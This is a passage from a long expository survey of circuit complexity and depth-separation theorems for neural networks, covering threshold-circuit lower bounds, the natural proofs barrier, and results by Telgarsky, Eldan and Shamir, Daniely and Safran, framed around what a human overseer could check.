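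For n = 100, the 101 rectangles have a combined imbalance of at most 101 × 2⁻⁵⁰ of the table. Yes-inputs and no-inputs each fill about half of the table, so the gate's rates of outputting 1 on the two kinds of input differ by at most about 202 × 2⁻⁵⁰. The discriminator lemma requires a difference of at least 1/s, so s must be larger than five trillion. Larger weights reduce this lower bound, but only by a polynomial factor if the weights are polynomial.

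### What large weights can do

A threshold gate with large weights can perform a complicated comparison in one step. For example, if it gives the bits of a ten-bit number x weights of 512, 256, …, 1 and the bits of another number the negatives of these weights, the sign of its sum shows which number is larger. For hundred-bit numbers, the largest weight is 2⁹⁹ and x's part of the sum can take 2¹⁰⁰ values. The proof above would have to allow for 2¹⁰⁰ rectangles, which would make its bound useless.

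Inner product needs exponentially many gates if the first-layer weights are polynomial, whatever the output weights are. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ∘ THR and THR ∘ THR*, credits this result to Jürgen Forster. Inner product also needs exponentially many gates if only the output weights are polynomial. This follows because, as *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) notes, small circuits with polynomial first-layer weights can compute everything that small circuits with polynomial output weights can. No comparable argument covers circuits with large weights in both layers.

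However, large weights save at most one layer. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, cite a result from the 1990s showing that any polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth k can be converted to one of depth k + 1 with polynomial weights. An overseer who cannot judge a sum with thirty-digit weights can ask for the deeper circuit with smaller weights.

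A depth-2 threshold circuit resembles a scorecard in which each item adds or subtracts points and the answer is yes if the total reaches a cutoff. *UPPᶜᶜ is Not Closed Under Intersection* (October 2026) shows that two scorecards cannot always be merged into a single one of similar size that says yes only when both do. Its example is a function with a polynomial-size scorecard on which every item is an AND of at most two bits. A single scorecard that checks whether two separate copies of the function both output yes needs 2^Ω(√n) items, even if each item may be a majority of any set of bits and the points may be arbitrarily large. If a third layer is allowed, one AND gate is enough to combine the two original scorecards.

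### Sigmoid units and the precision of a step

The units in Cybenko's approximation theorem are sigmoidal, so they output a number between 0 and 1, while a threshold gate outputs a single bit. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds*, a paper from November 2026, examines how much this helps networks compute yes-or-no functions. If the weights are polynomial and the network's outputs for yes and no differ by at least 1/nᵏ for some constant k, sigmoid networks and majority circuits of the same depth can simulate one another with only a polynomial increase in size. A sigmoid network of this kind with one hidden layer therefore needs exponentially many units to compute inner product.

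Threshold circuits and sigmoid networks differ in the number of wires they need to compute the parity of n bits. At depth 2, both need n² wires, up to logarithmic factors. At depth 3, a sigmoid network needs only a constant multiple of n, because one unit can take in all the bits and output a squashed version of their average. Each counting unit can then take that one number as input instead of n separate bits. Threshold circuits need more than linearly many wires at every fixed depth, because a threshold gate can output only 0 or 1.

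The margin condition matters as much as the weight condition. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves that if the margin can be arbitrarily small, depth-2 sigmoid networks with polynomial integer weights can compute exactly the same functions as small circuits with majority gates at the bottom and a threshold gate with arbitrary weights on top. For some functions, these circuits are exponentially smaller than circuits made only of majority gates. In effect, the network encodes the large weights in the last digits of its output.

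With no limit on weights or depth, a sigmoid network can compute inner product with a constant multiple of √(n log n) units, fewer than it has inputs, whereas threshold circuits of any depth need at least a constant multiple of n gates. The sigmoid network packs many bits into the digits of one real number, multiplies two such numbers and reads off the digit it needs. Nobody could check such a step without knowing the number to a great many digits, so the reduction in units doesn't help an overseer.

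### A checklist with a score

Andrew Yao in 1990, and Richard Beigel and Jun Tarui soon afterwards, proved that every function in ACC0 has a depth-2 circuit of quasi-polynomial size. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026) defines ACC0 as the functions computed by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and MODₘ gates, for any fixed m. A MODₘ gate tests whether the number of ones among its inputs is a multiple of m. The bottom layer of the depth-2 circuit consists of AND gates, each with at most (log n)ᶜ inputs for some constant c, and the output of the single top gate depends only on how many of those ANDs are 1.

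A quasi-polynomial function grows like 2^((log n)ᶜ) for a fixed c. It eventually overtakes every polynomial but stays far below an exponential. For n = 1,024 and c = 2, it is 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits, while 2ⁿ has 309.

A small example shows how the flattening works. Suppose a circuit receives thirty bits in three groups of ten and must decide whether at least two of the groups contain an odd number of ones. The natural circuit computes the parity of each group and then takes a majority. A circuit without the middle layer can instead compute a score, with one point for each bit that is 1 and two points for each pair of bits in the same group that are both 1. A group with z ones has z(z − 1)/2 such pairs, so it earns z + z(z − 1) = z² points. Dividing z² by 4 leaves a remainder of 0 if z is even and 1 if z is odd, so the remainder of the total score after division by 4 is the number of odd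 groups. The answer is yes if that remainder is 2 or 3. The score uses 30 single bits and 135 pairs, with each pair counted twice.

Squaring works for up to three groups. More groups require dividing by a larger power of 2, and the square then no longer leaves remainder 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd one. Other polynomials still give these remainders, and their degree grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which keeps the items short. Chen and colleagues use the same tool in their work on threshold circuits.

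Large OR gates need a different method, which takes the parity of a random subset of the gate's inputs. If all the inputs are 0, the parity is always 0, and if at least one is 1, the parity is 1 with probability one half. In the second case, ten independently chosen subsets all have parity 0 with probability 1/1,024. Yao's version of the theorem kept some randomness like this. Beigel and Tarui removed it, roughly by choosing the subsets using few random bits and adding up the results for every possible choice.

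This flattened circuit is much smaller than Valiant's, and the overseer can check each item on its own. But the list is still far too long to read, and a higher score does not necessarily make a yes verdict more likely. In the example, remainders of 2 and 3 mean yes, but one more point after 3 brings the remainder back to 0, which means no, so a single mistaken item can reverse the verdict.

Inner product can be computed from just n products xᵢyᵢ by checking whether an odd number of them equal 1. The exponential lower bound at depth 2 applies because a threshold gate can only check whether a sum passes a cutoff, not whether it is odd.

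The theorem does not allow threshold gates inside the original circuit, so it does not apply to neural networks in general. Nobody has proved a similar theorem for TC0.

### What nobody has proved

When the weights are unlimited, the known lower bounds for shallow threshold circuits are small polynomials. Kane and Williams proved the first superlinear lower bounds on the number of gates in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015). In 2016 Suguru Tamaki, and separately Josh Alman, Timothy Chan and Ryan Williams, raised the depth-2 bound to nearly n² gates, which remained the record until March 2026.

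| Result | Circuits | Lower bound, roughly | Hard function in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and Williams, 2015 | depth 2 | n^1.5 gates, n^2.5 wires | P |
| Kane and Williams, 2015 | depth 3, majority gate on top | n^1.5 gates, n^2.5 wires | P |
| Tamaki; Alman, Chan and Williams, 2016 | depth 2 | n^(2−ε) gates | E^NP |
| Chen and colleagues, March 2026 | depth 2 | n^(2.5−ε) gates | E^NP |
| Nag, August 2026 | depth 2 | n³ wires, less logarithmic factors | E^NP |

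P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. E^NP is much larger, because it allows a running time of 2^O(n) and single-step answers to any question in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even for E^NP, no one has ruled out that every function has a depth-2 threshold circuit with n³ gates. Nag's bound does hold on average, meaning that it applies even to circuits that agree with the function on only slightly more than half of all inputs.

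In the depth-3 bound, as in the 2026 proofs for AND/OR circuits, part of the hard function's input describes which function to evaluate. For any collection of fewer than about 2ⁿ candidate functions, some description gives a function that none of the candidates predicts noticeably better than chance. Kane and Williams fix most of the other input bits at random, which turns most of the bottom gates into constants. By the discriminator lemma, one of the remaining depth-2 pieces would have to predict the function noticeably better than chance. But these pieces have so few gates that there are fewer than about 2ⁿ possible pieces, so for some description none of them can. The sigmoid paper of November 2026 extends the bound to depth-3 sigmoid networks with polynomial weights and a noticeable margin. A sigmoid unit does not become constant after the random fixing, so the proof replaces it with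 a low-degree polynomial.

For greater depths, Krishnan and Mossel wrote in June 2026 that superpolynomial lower bounds for TC0 remain a central open problem. It is also open whether TC0 equals NC1, the class of functions that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates and logarithmic depth can compute. Every polynomial-size formula can be rebalanced to logarithmic depth, so NC1 includes every function that a polynomial-size tree of sub-questions can compute. If the two classes are equal, every such tree can be flattened into a polynomial-size circuit with a fixed number of layers of weighted scorecards.

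A slightly better lower bound on wires would show that TC0 and NC1 are different. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in the 1990s that parity at depth d needs about n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires, with c near 2.41. At depth 10 the exponent is only about 1.00015. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that proving a bound of this form for every c above 1, for one of the hardest functions in NC1, would be enough to separate the classes. Parity can't be that function because it is in TC0.

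The burst of AI-generated mathematics in autumn 2026 has not changed this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue as of October 7, lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, none of them about the size of threshold circuits. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, so no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Such circuits work with exact algebraic formulas, so a lower bound for them does not directly give one for threshold circuits.

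### The natural proofs barrier

In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason familiar methods stall at threshold circuits. Most lower-bound proofs identify a property that a hard function has but no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if a sizeable share of all functions have the property and a computer can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, which has 2ⁿ rows.

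The proof for inner product can be put in this form, using the property that the table of +1s and −1s has a small largest singular value, which measures how strongly the rows can line up with each other. This value is quick to compute from the table, and it is almost always small for a random table. The proof therefore also shows that nearly every function is hard for small depth-2 circuits with polynomial weights.

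Suppose that some class of circuits can compute pseudorandom functions. These come in families, and a secret key of modest length selects one member. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish that member from a function chosen at random. But a natural proof of a lower bound for the class would supply a test that can. The test checks for the property used in the proof. A random function has this property fairly often, but a pseudorandom function never does, because it has a small circuit in the class. The test takes time exponential in n because it reads the whole truth table. Razborov and Rudich rule out such a test by assuming a strong but widely believed form of the conjecture that pseudorandom functions exist, under which even a test this slow fails if the key is long enough.

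This argument starts to apply at depth 4. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, and also Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks, constructed candidate pseudorandom functions that threshold circuits of depth 4, polynomial size and polynomial weights can compute. If the candidates are secure, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial lower bound at depth 4 or beyond. Vardi and Shamir point out that no such barrier is known at depth 3, where strong bounds are also lacking. They also link the problem to ReLU networks, for which some depth separations would imply separations for threshold circuits. Transformers that answer without writing out steps also fall within TC0 under standard limits on numerical precision, so the missing lower bounds also limit what can be proved about them.

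The barrier does not rule out other kinds of proof, and around 2010 Ryan Williams developed one that derives lower bounds from algorithms. Suppose that every problem in a very large class such as E^NP had small circuits of a certain type. A machine could then guess a small circuit that describes the full record of an exponentially long computation, and check the record by analysing the circuit. If the analysis is even slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs, the machine contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some long computations cannot be sped up. So the small circuits cannot exist. The argument does not provide a test that random functions would pass. Williams used the checklist form of ACC0 circuits to build a fast enough algorithm for them, and so proved that NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, contains functions outside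 ACC0.

Chen and colleagues obtained their depth-2 bound in the same way. Earlier algorithms replaced the top gate with a polynomial whose degree is about the square root of the number of gates below it. The degree has to stay below n, which limited the method to circuits with fewer than n² gates. The new algorithm first fixes all but a few of the inputs. For most settings of the fixed inputs, fewer than n² of the bottom gates can still change. Each of the exponentially many settings leaves a different circuit, but a quasi-polynomial number of polynomials can handle nearly all of them. The algorithm works through each polynomial once and stores the results in a lookup table.

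## The first separations for neural networks, 2007 to 2017

Machine learning researchers drew on the circuit theorems of the 1980s years before anyone had a comparable theorem for networks that compute with real numbers. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) used them to argue against kernel machines, then among the most popular learning methods. A kernel machine compares an input with stored training examples and takes a weighted sum of the similarity scores, so it has one layer of template matching and one of addition. Bengio and LeCun called such designs shallow, including neural networks with one hidden layer.

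Bengio and LeCun's main examples were Boolean functions. Adding two N-bit numbers takes a number of gates proportional to N if each position passes its carry to the next, but a DNF formula can need on the order of 2ᴺ terms. Parity has a similar gap, and Håstad had found functions with such a gap for every depth. Bengio and LeCun concluded that "most functions that can be represented compactly by deep architectures" have no compact shallow form.

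This did not follow for neural networks. Håstad's theorem applies to circuits of AND and OR gates, and it is about particular functions, so it doesn't show that most functions are like them. Bengio and LeCun's own list of ways to compute parity includes a small two-layer circuit of threshold gates. Their theorem about parity shows only that kernel machines need exponentially many terms when they use a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance along a bell curve.

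Bengio and LeCun also suggested that how hard a function is for a shallow learner depends more on how often the function changes direction than on how many inputs it has. If an image of the letter W slides sideways, a pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A learner that matches templates needs examples for each of these changes. Eight years later, Matus Telgarsky proved a theorem of this kind about a function with a single input.

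### Folding an interval twenty times

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built his function from the tent map. For x between 0 and 1, two ReLU units can compute it:

t(x) = 2[x]₊ − 4[x − ½]₊.

The graph of t rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Since x and 1 − x give the same value, applying t folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length.

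We can feed the output into a second copy of the same two units. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first copy's output goes from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It does the same as x goes from ½ to 1 and the first copy's output returns to 0. The result has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2ᵏ pieces, with slopes alternating between 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ. In the rest of this section, tₖ is the tent map applied k times.

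For k = 20 this takes 40 hidden units, two in each of 20 layers, and gives 1,048,576 straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit's output bends only at the point where the unit switches on or off. A weighted sum of w such outputs can bend only at those w points, so it has at most w + 1 straight pieces. Matching t₂₀ exactly with one hidden layer therefore takes at least 1,048,575 units. One more is enough, with one unit for the initial slope and one for each bend.

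An overseer can easily check the deep version on any input. Each step doubles the number if it is at most ½, and otherwise subtracts it from 1 and doubles the result. Starting from 0.17, the twenty-line transcript begins 0.34, 0.68, 0.64, 0.72, 0.56. Every line uses the same rule, and Telgarsky notes that a recurrent network with three distinct units can compute tₖ by running k times. The version with one hidden layer is essentially a lookup table with a million entries.

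A network of intermediate depth can also compute t₂₀, using one hidden layer of 1,024 units to compute t₁₀ and a second layer of the same kind to apply t₁₀ to the result.

| Hidden layers | Folds per layer | Hidden units for t₂₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 5 | 128 |
| 5 | 4 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 |

Adding a second hidden layer reduces the number of units needed by 99.8 percent, much as adding a third layer of AND and OR gates reduced the number of gates needed for parity on a hundred bits. Going from twenty layers to ten requires no additional units.

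### Why a shallow network cannot even come close

Exact agreement on a million pieces is a demanding requirement, so the more useful theorem is about approximation. It uses 2ᵏ points spaced 1/2ᵏ apart, starting at 0. At these points, the function tₖ alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0. If an output of at least ½ counts as a yes and anything lower as a no, the correct answers alternate too, and the deep network gets every one right.

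A straight line crosses the height ½ at most once. A network with one hidden layer of w units has at most w + 1 straight pieces, so its answer changes at most w + 1 times, which leaves at most w + 2 stretches on which the answer stays the same. On a stretch containing p of the points, the correct answers alternate while the network's does not, so it gets at least (p − 1)/2 of them wrong. Adding up the stretches gives at least

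(2ᵏ − w − 2)/2

wrong answers. For k = 20, a network with a thousand hidden units is wrong on at least 49.95 percent of the points, so it does hardly better than a coin toss. With half a million units it is still wrong on at least 26 percent.

For networks with more layers, the proof bounds how fast the number of pieces grows. Adding two functions with p and q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, because the sum bends only where one of them bends. Feeding one function into the other can give up to p × q, because the inner function's values on each of its pieces may span every piece of the outer one. In a network with m units per layer, each unit adds up at most m functions from the layer below, which multiplies the number of pieces by at most m. Setting negative values to zero then at most doubles it, so after h hidden layers the output has at most (2m)ʰ pieces.

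The width is in the base of this expression and the depth is in the exponent. For k = 20, a network needs at least 524,288 pieces to misclassify fewer than a quarter of the points. That requires a width of at least 363 with two hidden layers, or at least 7 with five. The constructions in the table have widths of 1,024 and 16, which are within a factor of three of these minimums.

A year later, in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016), he extended the argument to inputs of any dimension and to average error. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average absolute error below 1/64 over the unit cube. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no network with at most 20 layers and 1,048,576 units can approximate it that closely. The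 deep network has fewer than 2ᵏ units only when k is at least 13.

The theorem also covers boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each question in a tree may compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff. If the trees have at most 2^(k³) nodes in total, their sum is also off by at least 1/64 on average. Such a tree cuts a line into at most as many intervals as it has nodes, and a sum of trees has no more cuts than the trees have in total. So an overseer who preferred to check decision trees instead of ReLU units would have an even longer list to check.

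The number of layers is cubic in k because the proof covers units that compute polynomials as well as ReLUs. For ReLU networks alone, 2ᵏ units in k layers can produce only about 2^(k²) pieces, so a little over k² folds are enough. Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* give this version, with 2k² + 4 layers, 3k² + 6 units and an average error of at least 1/32. For k = 20, the deep network shrinks to 804 layers and 1,206 units. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), also for ReLU networks, instead keeps the original k³ layers and raises the lower bound from about 2ᵏ to about 2^(k²) units.

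These theorems do not support Bengio and LeCun's claim about most functions. In the 2016 paper, Telgarsky also proved that the deep networks fit arbitrary data poorly. If roughly k⁹ points are given random yes-or-no labels, then with high probability every network of that size and shape gets at least a quarter of them wrong, whatever its weights. According to the lecture notes, training is also unlikely to produce a network that folds the interval like this. The network was constructed for the proof, and its output can change 2ᵏ times as fast as its input.

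### One added layer in many dimensions

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found an exponential gap between depth 3 and depth 2. Their function has d inputs and is nearly radial, meaning that its value depends almost entirely on the distance of the input from the origin,

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²).

Such a function is easy to approximate at depth 3. The first hidden layer approximates the square of each input separately, which takes a modest number of units per input because squaring is a function of one variable. The second hidden layer receives the sum of the squares and applies another function of one variable to it.

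A depth-2 network has no layer in which to compute the distance first. Eldan and Shamir proved that for every large enough d there are a function g and a probability distribution over inputs such that a depth-3 network of width proportional to d^(19/4) computes g, but every depth-2 network of width up to c · e^(cd) has an expected squared error of at least c. Here c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. The result holds for depth-2 networks with weights of any size.

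The proof starts from the form of a depth-2 network,

f(x) = f₁(⟨v₁, x⟩) + … + f_w(⟨v_w, x⟩),

where ⟨v, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs weighted by the numbers in v. Each hidden unit contributes one term, which changes only when x moves in the direction of v and stays constant when x moves at right angles to it. With two inputs, the graph of such a term looks like a sheet of corrugated iron.

The Fourier transform breaks a function down into waves. Each wave corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space, with the wave's direction giving the point's direction from the origin and its frequency giving the distance. A hidden unit's output varies in only one direction, like the height of a corrugated sheet, so its transform lies on a single line through the origin. The whole network's transform therefore lies on w lines, one for each hidden unit.

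To turn this picture into a bound on the error, Eldan and Shamir wrote the probability density as φ², the square of another function. The expected squared error is then

∫ (f − g)² φ² = ∫ (fφ − gφ)² = ∫ (F − G)²,

where F and G are the transforms of fφ and gφ. The last step works because a Fourier transform preserves the integral of a square. They chose φ so that its own transform is 1 inside a ball of volume 1 and 0 outside it. Multiplying by φ then thickens each line into a tube with the radius R of that ball, which is between √d/5 and √d/2. Outside the w tubes F is zero, so whatever part of G lies there counts in full towards the error.

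Because g is nearly radial, G is spread almost evenly over all directions, so what matters is how much of a sphere of radius 2R or more the tubes can cover. At exactly 2R, a tube covers the points within 30 degrees of its line. This is a third of the circle in two dimensions and 13 percent of the sphere in three. In a hundred dimensions it is about 1.5 × 10⁻³¹ of the sphere, so a billion billion tubes would together cover less than a trillionth of it. Further out, each tube covers an even smaller share.

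The remaining task, and most of the technical work, is to find a g whose transform has a fixed share of its mass that far out. Sharp edges produce high frequencies, so Eldan and Shamir used thin concentric spherical shells, with the function equal to 1 or −1 on each. There are on the order of d² shells, and each has at least half of its transform's mass beyond 2R. Choosing the signs at random keeps the shells' high frequencies from cancelling, so some choice of signs works. Finally, they smoothed the edges slightly so that a network with continuous units can compute the function.

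The argument uses only the directions v₁ to v_w, and the functions f₁ to f_w can be almost anything that does not grow too fast. If an overseer accepts a list in which each item takes one weighted score of the inputs and converts it into points using any such function, the list still needs exponentially many items. But if the items can also use the distance, computed and checked beforehand, one item is enough.

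It is unclear how much the theorem implies in practice. For d = 100, d^(19/4) is about three billion, before multiplying by a constant that Eldan and Shamir do not specify. They also chose the distribution to suit the proof, and it includes inputs arbitrarily far from the origin.

### Daniely's shorter proof

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gave a much shorter proof for inputs with a simple distribution. His functions take two points x and x′, chosen uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and depend only on their inner product ⟨x, x′⟩, which measures how closely the two directions agree. His main example is

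sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩).

As with the norm, a depth-3 network can compute the inner product first and then apply a function of one variable. A width of 16πd⁵/ε, with weights of at most 2πd³, is enough for a maximum error of ε. A depth-2 network with weights of at most 2ᵈ needs 2^Ω(d log d) hidden units to get below a certain constant error. This lower bound grows faster than the 2^Ω(d) in Eldan and Shamir's theorem.

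The proof resembles the discriminator lemma for threshold circuits, since it shows that no single unit overlaps much with the target. A hidden unit depends on only one weighted sum of x and one of x′. Daniely splits the target into components by degree. At degree n, the overlap between the target's component and any single unit is at most the unit's size divided by √N, where N is the number of independent patterns of degree n on the sphere. For d = 100 and the degree Daniely uses, d², N is around 10²³⁸. The sine oscillates too fast for low-degree components to capture it, so the network has to build the high-degree part from a vast number of units that each overlap with it only slightly.

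This also explains the limit on the weights. A unit with enormous weights can have an enormous output, so even a tiny relative overlap can be large in absolute terms. Weights as large as 2ᵈ weaken the bound considerably, but for d = 100, Daniely's formula still gives more than 10⁵⁵ units, if 100 dimensions are enough for his estimates to hold. Vardi and Shamir point out that Eldan and Shamir's theorem needs no limit on the weights.

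Daniely's result, which concerns inputs on a continuous surface, also has a predecessor for binary inputs. In 2013 James Martens and colleagues showed that inner product mod 2 separates depth 3 from depth 2 for neural networks with bounded weights. Hajnal and his coauthors had earlier used the same function to prove a lower bound for threshold circuits.

### Inside or outside a ball

Nobody would want a network to learn the functions in these proofs. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, looked for simpler ones. Their main example is the indicator of a ball, which is 1 if the input lies within distance 1 of the origin and 0 otherwise. Moving and stretching the ball gives similar functions, which can test, for example, whether a new case is close enough to a reference case. An overseer can check the answer by squaring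 the difference in each coordinate, adding up the squares and comparing the total with a cutoff.

For any continuous distribution of inputs, a depth-3 network can achieve an expected squared error of δ with a width on the order of d²/√δ, where the constant depends on the distribution. Safran and Shamir proved that, under some distribution, every depth-2 network has a squared error of at least a constant times 1/d⁴ unless its width is exponential in d.

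The fourth power comes from how they derived this result from Eldan and Shamir's theorem. A thin shell is a larger ball minus a smaller one, so the hard function is a signed sum of about d² pairs of balls. If small depth-2 networks could approximate each ball with a root-mean-square error well below 1/d², their signed sum would be a small depth-2 network that approximates the hard function with small error. Eldan and Shamir had shown that no such network exists, so at least one ball must have a root-mean-square error on the order of 1/d², which is 1/d⁴ when squared.

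For a hundred inputs, 1/d⁴ is 10⁻⁸, so the theorem leaves open whether a small depth-2 network could approximate the ball to within one percent, which would be accurate enough for most overseers.

Safran and Shamir also trained networks on the problem. They drew 500,000 training points in 100 dimensions, with random directions and distances from the origin spread evenly between 0 and 2, so about half the points lay inside the ball. They used another 50,000 points for validation. One network had depth 3, with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units. The other four had depth 2, with 100, 200, 400 and 800 hidden units. They trained all five with the same method, using batches of 100 examples.

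The depth-3 network clearly outperformed the others, although it had only about 10,000 parameters and the widest depth-2 network had about 80,000. Going from 100 to 200 units helped the depth-2 networks more than either later doubling, to 400 or to 800. Safran and Shamir attributed the gap to approximation error, meaning that no depth-2 network of these sizes fits the ball well.

Their theorem cannot explain a gap of this size. The root-mean-square errors in their plots are above 0.1, so the squared errors are about a million times larger than 10⁻⁸. The theorem also concerns a different distribution from the experiment's. Training may also have missed better depth-2 networks of the same width. The experiment does establish that ordinary training can find a good depth-3 network for this function, which nobody had shown for the tent map or for Eldan and Shamir's shells.

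Safran and Shamir proved a weaker separation for functions that depend on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, such as the amount by which that sum exceeds 1. A depth-3 network computes this function exactly with 2d units in its first hidden layer. For depth-2 networks, they proved only a lower bound on the width that is polynomial in the required accuracy. They suspected that the required width is much higher, because they knew of no depth-2 network with fewer than about 2ᵈ units that achieves better than constant error.

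### Depth that grows and a single added layer

| Result | Small deep network | Shallow networks ruled out | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky | 2k³ + 8 layers, 3k³ + 12 units | up to k layers and 2ᵏ units | works with one input; slope exponential in k |
| Eldan and Shamir | depth 3, width about d^(19/4) | depth 2, width up to exponential in d | special distribution; any weights |
| Daniely | depth 3, width about d⁵/ε | depth 2, width up to 2^Ω(d log d) | uniform distribution on spheres; weights up to 2ᵈ |
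| Safran and Shamir, ball | depth 3, width about d²/√δ | depth 2, width up to exponential in d | special distribution; only for squared errors below about 1/d⁴ |

In Telgarsky's theorem, the deep network gets deeper as the problem grows, and the shallow networks it beats have far fewer layers. The tent map cannot show that removing a single layer requires exponentially more units, because the increase is only polynomial. If a network with h + 1 hidden layers computes tₖ with about S units per layer, one with h hidden layers can compute it with about S^((h+1)/h) units per layer. Going from two hidden layers to one squares the width, and going from six to five raises it to the power 1.2.

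The same holds for another family of results, in which depth grows with the accuracy required. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is an infinite sum of tent maps:

x² = x − t₁(x)/4 − t₂(x)/16 − t₃(x)/64 − …

Stopping after nine tent maps leaves an error below one in a million. The lecture notes describe a network that does this with 27 units, three per tent map, if connections may skip layers. A network with one hidden layer needs about 350 units for the same accuracy. For an error of one in a trillion, the deep network uses 57 units and the one with a single hidden layer needs about 350,000. Safran and Shamir proved that the gap exists for many curved functions, even if only the average error matters. Dmitry Yarotsky independently found related results at about the same time, as did Shiyu Liang and R. Srikant.

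Unlike the tent map, squaring is a function people use every day, but the gap between deep and shallow networks matters only at high precision. Five line segments can approximate x² to within 0.005 over the whole interval, so an overseer who needs a risk score to two decimal places could read it off a five-segment chart.

The results of Eldan and Shamir, Daniely, and Safran and Shamir all concern the layer that lets a network compute an intermediate quantity from all the inputs before applying a function to it. Without that layer, every hidden unit has to work from the raw inputs. This requires a much larger network only when the number of inputs, d, is large, and the early proofs also relied on steep functions, inputs that spread out as d grows, or accuracy requirements that tighten with d. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, were the first to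 prove a separation with all three held constant, for depth-2 networks with at most exponentially large weights.

No result up to 2017 separated depth 3 from depth 4. Telgarsky thought it natural to expect a gap between k and k + 1 layers for every k when the network has many inputs. Rossman, Servedio and Tan had just proved an average-case version of this for AND/OR circuits. Safran proved such a hierarchy for ReLU networks only in August 2026.

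## One more layer at every depth, and the conditions attached, 2019 to 2026

Before anyone had separated depth 4 from depth 3, a paper raised doubts about what the theorems for depths 3 and 2 had established. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks: What is Actually Being Separated?*, pointed out that the hard functions in those theorems oscillate very quickly. Eldan and Shamir's function takes the value 1 or −1 on each of about d² thin shells. Daniely's takes two unit vectors x and x′, and since ‖x + x′‖² = 2 + 2⟨x, x′⟩, it equals, up to its sign,

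sin(½πd³‖x + x′‖²).

For d = 100, this goes through a million full waves as ‖x + x′‖² rises from 0 to 4. Few judgments that an overseer would want to check oscillate this rapidly. A credit score, for example, hardly moves when the applicant's income changes by a dollar.

Steepness also trades off against accuracy and domain size. Dividing a function by its Lipschitz constant L reduces the constant to 1 but also divides every approximation error by L. Stretching the domain by a factor of L also reduces the constant to 1 and doesn't change the errors, but it puts the inputs L times as far from the origin. A lower bound for a steep function is therefore also a lower bound for a gentle function at high accuracy or on a large domain. According to Safran, Reichman and Valiant, if the slope and domain size are both constant, Eldan and Shamir's theorem applies only to errors on the order of 1/d⁵,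 and Daniely's to errors on the order of 1/d³. With d = 100 inputs, these are one in ten billion and one in a million. An open question in the 2019 paper was whether any exponential gap between depths 3 and 2 would remain if slope, accuracy and domain size all stayed fixed while d grew.

### Slowly varying functions at depth 2

Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved that a depth-2 network of width exp(O(ε⁻⁹ log(d/ε))) can approximate any 1-Lipschitz radial function to within ε at every point of the unit ball. For any fixed ε, this width is polynomial in the dimension d.

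Surprisingly, units that each vary in only one direction can do this. The construction starts with units that output exp(⟨w, x⟩), where w is a random direction. The average of this output over all directions depends only on ‖x‖, because every direction counts equally. For any d, the mean of 36/ε² such units can stay within ε of that average throughout the ball, and a few ReLU units can replace each exponential one. Combining copies whose inputs are scaled down by different amounts cancels the unwanted powers and leaves any chosen even power of ‖x‖, such as ‖x‖² or ‖x‖⁴. A polynomial in these powers then approximates the target.

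The width is polynomial in d only in a technical sense. For ε = 0.1, ε⁻⁹ is a billion, so the bound grows like d to a power on the order of a billion. The 2019 paper suggests that a better proof might reduce the exponent of 9, but the construction would still need a width at least exponential in 1/ε. The theorem removes one argument that a short flat version is impossible, but it does not provide a flat version that an overseer could read.

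The same paper showed that if d is fixed instead, a width polynomial in 1/ε is enough. But no width polynomial in both d and 1/ε is enough for every slowly varying radial function. One counterexample is the cone max{0, 1 − ‖x‖}, which does not oscillate. Under a suitable distribution, a depth-2 network needs exponential width to approximate it with an error on the order of 1/d⁶, or 10⁻¹² when d = 100.

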